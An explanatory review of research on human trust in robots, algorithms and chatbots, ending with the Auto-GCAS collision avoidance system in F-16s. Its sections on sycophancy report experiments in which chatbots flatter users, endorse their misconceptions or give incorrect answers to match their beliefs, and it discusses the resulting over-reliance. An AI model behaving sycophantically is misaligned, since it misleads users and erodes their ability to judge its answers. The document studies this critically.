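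Even an imperfect attempt to fix a problem may help. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which people reported significantly more trust in a robot that attempted a repair than in one that did nothing. But it also describes an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that hadn't responded to its first failure. *Robot Broken Promise* similarly found significantly lower trust after a broken promise than after a general apology.

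The evacuation experiment ended with the first decision after the robot's promise, so the promise may have looked effective partly because no one had yet seen whether the robot would keep it. To separate the effect of words from the effect of behaviour, researchers could have a robot apologise or say nothing after an error, and then either fix the fault or repeat it. It would be worrying if people trusted a robot that apologised and repeated its mistake more than one that said nothing and fixed the fault.

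### Letting people correct the output

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen that the algorithm is more accurate overall.

The same researchers then looked for a way to reduce this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), people chose between using their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, and their pay depended on how accurate the forecasts were. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

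*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that it made little difference how much people could change the algorithm's forecast. They seemed to want some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more control. People who could modify the algorithm were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the algorithm was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

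Letting people make only small changes to a forecast also limits how much worse they can make it. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a student will score 60, and a teacher can change this by up to 2 points. If the student scores 65, the algorithm was off by 5, and the teacher's forecast can be off by 7 at most. If the teacher rejects the algorithm and predicts 45, the error is 20. So even if people's changes make the algorithm's forecasts slightly worse, this kind of control can still benefit those who would otherwise have ignored the algorithm.

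These findings are mainly about reliance. They also don't establish that people distrust algorithms in particular, because participants chose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. Tse (2024) cites an argument by Logg, Minson and Moore that people may prefer their own judgement to anyone else's advice. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's in some tasks.

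The aversion may also be easier to remove than early results suggested. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) found that showing people how accurate algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback on their choices. This is arguably a better remedy when the algorithm is more accurate, because it gives people a reason to rely on its forecasts without having to adjust them to feel in control.

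### When a user corrects a chatbot

The algorithm in these experiments let people change a forecast, which is different from learning from the change. If a traveller tells a chatbot that a meeting is in Lisbon, not Madrid, the chatbot might apologise and leave the itinerary as it was, or correct the city but keep the hotel in Madrid. A more responsive chatbot would also rebook the hotel and use the right city from then on.

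Research on how chatbots should handle mistakes has focused on how they word their responses. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people compared pairs of chatbot responses, each with an error, an apology and a resolution. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error. When the error involved bias, they preferred apologies that acknowledged its emotional impact. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up. Because people were comparing finished exchanges, the study doesn't show whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer.

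TU Dortmund gives examples of other responses, including a chatbot admitting that the user is right or asking the user to point out the error. An online experiment with 357 people compared similar responses after a simulated shop's chatbot had misunderstood a customer or failed to understand them. Apologies and explanations both raised trust compared with no repair attempt, but asking questions did not. Perhaps people don't want to check the chatbot's work, although a good question could keep it from repeating the mistake.

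A test of responsivity would have people correct a chatbot themselves and would vary whether the chatbot applies each correction only to the current answer or also to later ones. Some corrections would need to be mistaken, because a chatbot that accepts every correction will sometimes agree with a user who is wrong.

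## Can responsivity win trust that a machine has not earned?

People might trust a responsive machine because it serves them better, or only because it pleases them. Average trust would rise in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to measure trust separately when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

### A test for calibration

In an invented example, a company tests two versions of a chatbot that answers tax questions. Both give the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right. The plain version gives only the answer, while the attentive version also thanks users for their questions and mentions things they said earlier. After each answer, users estimate how likely it is to be right.

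| Average estimate that the answer is right | Plain version | Attentive version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the 60 right answers | 70% | 75% |
| For the 40 wrong answers | 45% | 70% |

Users of the plain version give an average estimate of 60 per cent, which matches its accuracy. Users of the attentive version give an average of 73 per cent, although its answers are no better, so they overtrust it. They are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since their estimates for the two differ by only 5 points, compared with 25 for the plain version. If a study reported only average trust, the attentive version would look like a success.

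A feature that raises trust equally in right and wrong answers can help people who trust a machine too little. But once their average trust matches the machine's accuracy, the same feature produces overtrust. From then on, a feature improves calibration only if it raises trust more when the machine is right than when it is wrong.

Researchers can apply a similar test to reliance, which Park's slow algorithm passed.

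### Following a robot that had got lost

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots used a mock fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly college students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led some volunteers into the wrong room first and circled twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door to find the robot lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

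In the main experiment, published as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost. The other volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures, including one in which the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that, across all the tests, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, and all 13 who hadn't seen it fail followed it.

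The back exit might have been safe, so following the robot there wasn't necessarily a mistake. The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from a test in which the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture and some people still went towards it.

It is less clear that people trusted the robot. When the researchers asked, 81 per cent said following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues think people inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. Many hadn't noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

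The experiment also didn't include a less responsive robot for comparison. The robot offered guidance when people needed it, but they might have followed an arrow painted on a board just as readily.

Similar experiments on a computer screen have not produced such complete obedience. In Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, far fewer people followed the robot after a detour. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 12 per cent followed a robot that had taken a detour if a crowd was running the other way. The pandemic forced the team to postpone plans to repeat their simulations with real robots. In the smoke experiment, only seeing the robot make mistakes during the emergency stopped people from following it.

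People may also comply with a robot they suspect could be dangerous. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked people to let it in. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of them let it in anyway.

Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, provides better evidence that helpful features can cause overtrust. In two studies of recommendation systems, with 526 and 529 people, Rodriguez found that explaining the recommendations and giving people control over the system could lead to overtrust. A responsive machine might well do both. Making the recommendations less reliable reduced the problem, because people then used their own judgement more. This could be useful in training, but few designers would want to make a finished product less reliable to reduce people's trust in it.

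### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when that makes its answers less accurate. It can look a lot like responsivity, because in both cases the machine adapts its answer to what the user thinks.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half used a version that tended to endorse what they had done, and the others used a version that didn't. People trusted the sycophantic version more, rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

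Some of these people may have been in the right, since nobody independent judged their conflicts. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment with 804 people by using written disputes in which online readers had agreed that one person was in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person. Reading a sycophantic answer raised their rating of how right the person was by about two points, and they again trusted the sycophantic AI more.

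People don't seem to trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them even more than usual. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each talk with one of four versions of the same language model about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and two others to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the default version no special instructions. They also tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

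| Version | Right answers after pressure |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Agreeable | 44.7% |
| Very agreeable | 8.7% |

People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26). Their trust in the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from their trust in the default, which already agreed with users most of the time. So people seem to trust a chatbot less when it agrees with them less than usual, but extra agreement does not seem to increase their trust.

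However, Naveed and Fain had also told the accuracy-first version to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its honesty. Participants were also discussing matters of opinion, so they had few chances to notice that it was more accurate. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly across versions.

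### What happens to people's judgement?

In the experiment closest to the calibration test, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. They designed the chatbots to behave alike unless a student's question contained a misconception, which one chatbot would endorse and the other would correct.

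With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average about 49 per cent of the possible improvement in the program. With the sycophantic one, they achieved about 5 per cent, which was not reliably above zero. They over-relied on unhelpful answers in 47 per cent of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent with the corrective one. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference.

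In this experiment, sycophancy didn't raise trust, but trust also didn't fall when the chatbot's advice got worse, which is enough to make trust less well calibrated. The effect on students' work may be larger than in ordinary use, because Bo and colleagues made the chatbots differ as much as possible in how they handled misconceptions and encouraged students to tell the chatbots their own theories.

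Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more encouraging results in a much larger experiment. 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how to invest money and how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then discussed some of the decisions with an AI model. The model offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the AI. Their decisions also became slightly more accurate where there was a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82 per cent had expected the AI to push people further apart.

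When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, people's decisions converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than without the AI. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

They explain this by proposing that people expect some sycophancy and discount it. If a friend praises every haircut you get, you learn little from the praise but a lot from any hesitation. This would also explain why decisions converged less among people who used AI less often, since they would have had less practice discounting sycophancy. Bo and colleagues likewise found that sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often.

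People who don't make this allowance could be misled even if they otherwise reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy as a sampling problem. If a chatbot selects evidence because it fits what you already believe, and you treat that evidence as a fair sample, you will become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

The two experiments on judgement also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Bo and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that corrected people. A sycophantic chatbot could be better than no AI and still much worse than one that corrects people.

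### When flattery lowers trust

In Sun and Wang (2025), *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either moved towards the person's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average authenticity rating | Presented both sides | Moved towards the person's opinion |
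| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement seemed less authentic when it came with compliments and more authentic when the tone was neutral. These differences in perceived authenticity were associated with differences in trust. Sun and Wang suggest that agreement and praise together make people suspect the chatbot is trying to manipulate them. If so, obvious flattery is less of a threat to calibration than quiet agreement. The effects were small, though, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81.

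Trust can also fall when a chatbot agrees with something plainly false. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used a model that gave incorrect answers to match what they seemed to believe. This group chose to trust the model only 58 per cent of the time, and their reported trust in it fell over the course of the task, while reported trust rose among people using an ordinary model. Bo and colleagues' students, who were still learning the subject, probably found it much harder to tell when the chatbot agreed with a mistake.

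### Signals without substance

A machine can seem responsive without doing anything useful. For example, it can show a progress message when it isn't doing any work, or give a reason that explains nothing. In a psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even an empty one.

Nayyar and colleagues used an evacuation simulation to test whether this works for robots. The robot first led about 240 people on an obvious detour. During the emergency, it asked them to follow it while a crowd ran the other way.

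| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
| --- | --- |
| No message | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit | 44% |

The empty reason, "because I am a robot", roughly doubled the share of people who followed compared with no message, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The no-message figure also came from an earlier experiment, which further weakens the comparison. The empty reason did hardly better than a request with no reason.

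Nayyar and colleagues treat the last message as the informative one, and it worked best. But the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's, so the reason that persuaded most people was misleading. An explanation that sounds informative may be more dangerous than an empty one, because people in a hurry can't check it.

Added delay seems to be a weaker signal, since the pauses in Tan and colleagues' experiment made no clear difference to trust.

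These experiments don't show whether warning people about these signals would help, because none compared users who were told beforehand that a pause, a compliment or a reason was empty with users who weren't. The closest evidence is mixed. Frequent AI users seem to allow for sycophancy without being warned, but people in the smoke experiment followed a robot that an experimenter had just told them was broken.

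A general warning could also fail to calibrate trust. Someone who reads that chatbots flatter their users may discount every agreement, even when the chatbot is right to agree. Their average trust would fall, perhaps to a more suitable level, but they would be no better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Warnings about particular answers, like those in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, would help more if the machine could detect when it was likely to be wrong.

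### Is flattery a failure of responsivity?

People who favour the relational view can reply that none of this counts against responsivity, because a sycophantic chatbot does none of what Chiou and Lee ask for. They want useful responses that put shared goals first, and endorsing a student's mistake doesn't qualify. They also want the machine to state its limits when those limits matter, which they contrast with showing off the machine in cases it handles well and leaving the rest to a terms-of-use document.

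Bo and colleagues' experiment illustrates the distinction. Before each answer, another language model identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. Both versions of the chatbot received this information, but only one used it to help the student, so only that one was responsive by Chiou and Lee's definition.

This is a fair reading of the definition, and it gives designers a reason not to treat pleasing the user as the goal. It is harder to apply when someone talks to a chatbot alone, because there may be no commander or team to set a shared goal. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may want reassurance now and also want the friendship back next month. A chatbot that put the friendship first would be deciding which of the person's own goals mattered more.

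But this reply does little to resolve the worry about unearned trust, because people can't directly see whether a machine meets its definition of responsive. They see that the machine remembers what they said, takes its time and seems to understand them, and a sycophantic machine can do all of that. It therefore matters whether people trust a responsive machine more than one that imitates responsivity, and the students in Bo and colleagues' study didn't.

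The reply could also make it impossible to show that responsivity causes overtrust, if researchers decide that a machine wasn't responsive whenever people trusted it too much. They can avoid this by having independent judges rate the machine's responsivity before anyone measures trust in it. A machine might state its limits clearly and serve shared goals, and people might still rely on it for things it had told them it couldn't do. That would be a case of responsivity causing overtrust, provided that people relied less on an equally accurate machine that the judges had rated as less responsive.

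There is some evidence that a machine can correct people without losing their trust. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot did lose some, but Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot got about the same ratings as the sycophantic one. It was also friendlier, with answers that might begin "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". The experiment had only 24 students, so it could have missed a small loss of trust. The students also didn't rate the corrective chatbot higher for being right, so a company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

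## How strong is the evidence, and can responsivity be measured?

Few of the experiments on delay, adaptation, cooperation and error were designed to test responsivity itself. A team at Arizona State University is trying to measure it directly but has not yet shown that it affects trust. Many other experiments changed something else along with responsivity, and most involved only one session per participant. The most realistic evidence comes from fighter pilots whose aircraft can take control to avoid hitting the ground, but it consists mainly of interviews.

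### Five criteria for a responsive machine

The Arizona State project, which the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supports, began when experts on Chiou and Lee's team listed problems that arise when people work with machines and might affect trust. They ended up with 15 items, which they grouped into five criteria. The examples in the last column are invented and concern an assistant that helps an ambulance dispatcher.

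| Criterion | What the machine should do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Have the information, time and equipment it needs, and report promptly when it doesn't | Warns that it has lost track of two ambulances |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and preferences, and notice missed signals | Points out an urgent call that the dispatcher has overlooked |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take the initiative when appropriate | Drafts assignments but leaves the dispatcher to send them |
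| Contextualisation | Monitor its surroundings and its own condition | Allows for a road that has just flooded |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals ahead of one person's goals | Proposes the nearest ambulance, though the dispatcher wants to keep it in reserve |

The team then checked the list against published research. They ran 16 searches, mostly in engineering and psychology databases, combining terms such as "adaptability" with "trust" and with words for machines and people. The searches and references from key articles produced 2,981 different titles. The team prioritised 315 of them (11 per cent), based on their titles and on whether they appeared in more than one database.

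Chiou and Lee report substantial support for all five criteria, and several articles that connect them with trust. They found no gaps in the list. Support was much easier to find for some items, such as feedback and learned preferences, than for others.

These searches are a reasonable way to check that the criteria aren't just one team's hunches. They could also have exposed a bad criterion, because the team looked for studies that counted against the list as well as for it. But they are much less able to show that the list is complete. A search for "adaptability" and "trust" finds articles about adaptability, so searches built around the experts' own terms could easily miss a quality that people care about but none of the experts thought of.

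Finding support is also easy in a large literature. Suppose 40 experiments had tested a quality that has no effect on trust. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two would find an effect by chance, one of them probably in the expected direction. To learn whether the quality matters, a reviewer would have to count all 40 experiments, including any unpublished ones.

The team also reworded some items to fit the literature better. That probably improved them, but the same literature can't then serve as an independent test of the new wording. For a harder test, researchers could take a sample of experiments in which trust rose or fell and ask people who hadn't seen the criteria to describe what caused the change in each. If many of the causes fitted none of the five criteria, the list would be incomplete. Chiou and Lee call their work preliminary and planned to turn the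 criteria into a rating tool and test it on people.

### Rating a machine with MATRIX

By September 2025, when Lee and colleagues presented the tool at a workshop, it had six criteria and 23 items. They had renamed three criteria, changing ability to "functionality", human-centred to "anticipatory" and prioritisation to "aligning". They had also added communication, which covers how well the machine sends and receives information, including information about its own limits. They call the tool MATRIX, short for Method of Assessing Technology through Responsivity across Interaction eXperiences.

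Each item describes something a machine might do, such as adapting to a person's habits or detecting that they have missed something relevant. The rater records how beneficial this would be, from "not relevant" to "critical", and how often it applies, from "never" to "always". They then rate the machine's responsivity on that item from 1 (low) to 4 (excellent).

Asking about benefit is a good idea, because a machine shouldn't lose marks for lacking something its users don't need. But it then matters how the tool scores irrelevant items. In the team's sample form, a machine gets an "excellent" for detecting missed information, even though the rater has marked that item "not relevant" and "never". The five ratings average 3 with that item and 2.75 without it. The form is probably only an illustration, but including or excluding such items could change which of two machines ranks higher.

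Users also can't always see what they are rating. If an analyst overlooks a document and the machine doesn't mention it, the analyst won't know there was anything to detect, and may give the machine a good rating on the item that covers this kind of failure. Test engineers could avoid this problem by planting documents that people tend to overlook and counting how often the machine points them out.

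Lee and colleagues also ran a survey in which responsivity scores were significantly higher when a machine performed a task it was suited to than one it wasn't. This shows that people's ratings respond to the situation, as the team intended, but almost any measure of competence would show the same difference. People would probably also rate a dishwasher as more reliable, useful and trustworthy after watching it wash plates than after watching it try to wash a carpet. To show that MATRIX measures something other than competence, the team would need to compare equally competent machines.

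### The MASTOPIA test

Lee and colleagues designed a more direct experiment using a testbed called MASTOPIA. Participants act as intelligence analysts and go through hundreds of news documents to identify a terrorist threat and its details. A language model helps them search and summarise. One version of the model is designed to be highly responsive and the other isn't. The team planned for 110 participants from the general population, and wanted to know how responsivity relates to performance and trust, and whether people's behaviour during the task could predict it.

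ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory for intelligence and security, funds the research. Its *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems* describes a testbed that combines OpenAI's GPT models with a system that retrieves relevant documents from a simulated collection. The researchers record what people do and how they communicate with the model, and hope to measure how the dependence between the two changes over time. They hypothesize that people will trust a more responsive system more, and that people and the system will then perform better together.

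In the pilot, people rated the highly responsive version as more responsive, and their ratings of it varied less. This result, called a manipulation check, shows that participants noticed the difference the team had built in. It doesn't show whether that difference affected their trust, and the team did not appear to have published any results on that question by early December 2026.

The pilot also showed that people found the items easier to interpret when the wording fitted the machine and the task, and it found evidence of copying and pasting. This could be useful, since someone who pastes the model's answer into a report without checking it is clearly relying on it. But people in a hurry might do the same with a model they didn't trust.

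How much the full experiment can show depends on how the two versions differ. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with each version's answer to the question "Who is the terrorist?" If the responsive version names the right person more often, any extra trust might be due to its accuracy rather than its responsivity. But the task has a big advantage. The threat is simulated, so the researchers know the solution and could check whether people believed the model more when it was right than when it was wrong.

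It isn't certain that they will. ARLIS wants the project to identify factors that increase the adoption of AI for intelligence work, and Julie Marble, who directs its human-machine systems division, welcomes concepts that "increase people's willingness to rely on AI". ARLIS also mentions appropriate trust, but the two aims can conflict, because a feature that makes analysts rely on a mistaken model increases adoption. DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* reports that the Pentagon office that supported the Arizona State work goes further, requiring tests to help show whether users' trust "is justified given the evidence". MATRIX can't show this by itself, since it rates the machine and doesn't compare anyone's trust with the machine's performance.

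It is also somewhat unclear what a MATRIX score measures. Chiou and Lee describe the tool as a combined measure of a machine's trustworthiness and the team's effectiveness, while ARLIS calls it a measure of "trustability". The hypothesis is that responsivity leads to trust, which then improves performance. If a high responsivity score already counts as evidence of trust, the hypothesis is true by definition. The experiment can avoid this by comparing the trust ratings and performance of people who used the two versions, instead of correlating one set of ratings with another. Correlations would be less convincing because someone who liked the model might rate it highly on everything.

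### Are the trust scales any good?

A measure of responsivity has to be compared with a measure of trust, and researchers use too many different trust measures. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed questionnaires about trust in automation and robots. They found that different groups of researchers use different terms for similar things and similar terms for different things. Established researchers tend to keep using the questionnaire they know, while newcomers often write their own. Only some questionnaires are well tested, and researchers still commonly ask just a single question.

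Kohn and colleagues likewise complain that inexperienced researchers too often use home-made scales that nobody has validated. They also think researchers often measure something next to trust and call it trust. In Roger Mayer's model of trust in organisations, which they use to sort the measures, only one of the six components is trust itself. The others are its causes, its context and its results. The following statements, all invented, might appear in questionnaires about a robot that clears tables:

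- "I usually trust machines" measures a general tendency to trust.
- "The robot is good at handling glass" measures perceived trustworthiness.
- "I would be willing to let the robot carry my best glasses" is closest to trust.
- "I let the robot carry most of the glasses" measures reliance.

If the robot starts asking people where they keep the glasses, their answers to the last two might change while the second stays the same. A researcher who asked only about the robot's skill would conclude that being considerate has no effect. Another who asked only about reliance would find a large effect and might wrongly attribute it to trust. Kohn and colleagues point out that results can be inconsistent or fail to replicate when the scale doesn't match what the researcher changes. This may partly explain why studies of response time and trust repair disagree so much.

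A questionnaire can also leave it unclear whom or what people trust. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, a 2026 audit of research on teams of people and AI, distinguishes trust in the AI from trust between human teammates, in the mixed team, and in the organisation that uses the system. It argues that none of these can stand in for another. For example, a nurse may follow a hospital's diagnostic software because she trusts the people who approved it. Making the software more responsive might then barely change how much she relies on it, at least until she has worked with it for a while.

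Lee and colleagues also object that the existing scales suit supervisory control, where a scale's designer can assume that the machine has one job, that only the person's trust in it matters, and that the two don't keep changing who does what. A scale for a more equal partnership might also need questions about whether the machine adjusts to the person and serves their common goals. Kohn and colleagues deliberately limited their review to one operator supervising automation, and they cite evidence that people relate to autonomous teammates in distinctly different ways.

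This could mean that experimenters have underestimated the effect of responsivity because their scales weren't sensitive to it. But older kinds of rating have picked up some effects that look like responsivity. Participants in Parasuraman and Miller's flight simulator gave higher trust ratings to the assistant that didn't interrupt, and Bhat and Shi's participants gave higher ratings to the adviser that adopted their priorities. Adding questions about responsivity to a trust scale would also bring back the problem of circularity, because a machine would get a higher trust score just for adapting.

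Razin and Feigh are more optimistic. They matched up the terms used in the best-validated questionnaires and combined the results of experiments that had used them. They conclude that the questionnaires are converging on a common structure, so at least some of the disorder comes from inconsistent labels. That would make old results easier to compare. However, if nearly all the questionnaires were written with a supervised machine in mind, they could agree with each other and still leave out something that matters to people who work alongside a more independent machine.

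### What else changed in the experiments?

In many experiments that seem to support responsivity, the more responsive machine also differed in some other way.

| Experiment | Difference of interest | What else differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues' drone search | How fast the advice came | The slower AI was right more often |
| Chiou's two hospitals | How often the agent agreed to help | The less helpful agent also interrupted more |
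| Mangalindan and colleagues' shelf robot | Asking for help at the right time | The other robot never asked at all |
| Wang and colleagues' promise-breaking agents | How fairly the agent played | The agents also wrote different messages |
| Naveed and Fain's chatbots | Accuracy or agreement | The most accurate version was also brief and gave less praise |

The results still have value despite these differences, some of which are hard to avoid. A machine that responds better to the situation will usually do its job better too, so trust will rise for both reasons. Which reason it was may not matter to a designer choosing between two finished products, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to improve, because making a machine more accurate takes different work from making it more considerate.

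Several experimenters separated the two, including Parasuraman and Miller, who used two levels of reliability, Bailey and colleagues, who used copied schedules, and Efendić and colleagues, who randomly assigned response times. These designs aren't expensive, and it is a pity that more researchers haven't used them.

Many of the experiments were also small. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experimenter has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trust only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same probability takes about 390 people per group. Experiments in which everyone tries both machines need fewer people, but with only 10 or 20 participants they can still easily miss effects of a realistic size.

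Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate its size. Suppose that considerate timing raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations. With 20 people per group, the result will be statistically significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.64, more than three times the true value. If journals mainly publish significant results, most published effects will therefore be much too large. The finding that a polite assistant made up for a 20-point drop in reliability came from 16 people, so it may be exaggerated.

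Most of the large experiments took place online, often with situations that participants only read about or imagined, like Efendić and colleagues' slow predictions. Trust requires some vulnerability, so participants with nothing to lose may be reporting a general impression instead of trust. Even when money was at stake, they often risked only pennies. Many laboratory participants were students, who may be more used to new software than a typical factory worker or nurse.

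Responsivity is especially hard to study in a single session. One of Chiou and Lee's criteria concerns what a machine learns about a person from their history together, and an hour provides little history. Trust also changes with experience. Kohn and colleagues note that as people get to know a machine, their general readiness to trust matters less, and the weight they give to its ability and apparent motives changes too. People might like a feature in the first ten minutes but find it annoying by the third week. They might also not appreciate a machine that avoids interrupting them until they have worked with one that doesn't.

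### An autopilot that waits until the last moment

Field studies avoid some of these problems, since people who use a machine in their work have more time with it and often more to lose. The most detailed are of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which the US Air Force uses in F-16 fighters. Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or blacked out in a hard turn. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not respond to. Auto-GCAS takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

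Pilots can switch the collision avoidance system off, so it protects them only if they leave it on. The designers therefore followed three principles, in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision came last because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and they would probably turn the system off if it kept taking control of the aircraft during a mission.

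The designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at their own limit of comfort, to find out when a takeover would be welcome. The pilots then rated how anxious they were, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a takeover stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

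In an invented example, pilots resent any takeover that comes more than 1.5 seconds before that last moment, so the system has to act within a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds. In that time, an aircraft descending at 50 metres a second covers 75 metres, and one descending at 150 metres a second covers 225. A rule based on height alone would therefore act too early for the slow descent or too late for the fast one. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, and measuring the nuisance in time was new.

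Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and interviewed them in sessions of 20 minutes to an hour. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They wanted a takeover to be timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle pull-up would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still have good reasons to be heading for the ground.

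The pilots gave other reasons too. They had seen the system work in tests and knew it was highly reliable. (Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.) The system pulled up the way pilots learn to. It also showed two arrowheads on the pilot's display, which moved towards each other as the aircraft approached the point of takeover, so pilots could see a takeover coming.

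Lyons, who studies trust at the Air Force Research Laboratory, has contrasted Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on office computers. Lyons told Air University that the paper clip "had zero shared intent with its users and got in their way". The comparison is fair and illustrates well what Chiou and Lee mean by useful responses.

The pilots' accounts are probably the best evidence that timing and interference matter to people whose lives depend on a machine, but they don't separate responsivity from reliability. A takeover that comes too early is badly timed if the aircraft was heading for the ground, but it is a false alarm if the pilot was about to pull up anyway. No group of pilots flew with a reliable but badly timed version for comparison. People may also not know which features produced their trust, so the order of their stated reasons isn't a reliable guide to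 the size of each effect.

The way the Air Force developed the system may also have increased trust. The designers had set its timing by what pilots found acceptable. Niedober (2014) studied the history of Auto-GCAS and drew lessons from its engineers about how culture and organisation, as well as the system's capability, influence trust. If pilots trusted Auto-GCAS partly because its engineers had listened to them, they might have trusted an identical system less if it came from a company that hadn't consulted them.

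### Do ordinary pilots agree?

Test pilots are unusual users, so the researchers then studied pilots in ordinary fighter units. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year study, starting with visits to Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report on interviews from the first year in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. F-16 pilots generally liked the system. Their trust changed as they learned of lives it had saved, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware problems. They also reported that activations had not damaged their reputations, although many researchers would have expected pilots to worry about this after a takeover.

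Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots mostly trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement based on interviews. A stricter test of calibration would ask pilots what they expect the system to do in a range of situations, including some it can't handle, and compare their answers with what it would do.

In an online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation of the system. The rest must have based their trust on training, other people's stories, the display, or the fact that the system had not interfered with their flying. That last experience may be quite important, since the designers put so much effort into preventing interference. But trust based on stories and training may be as much trust in the Air Force as in the system.

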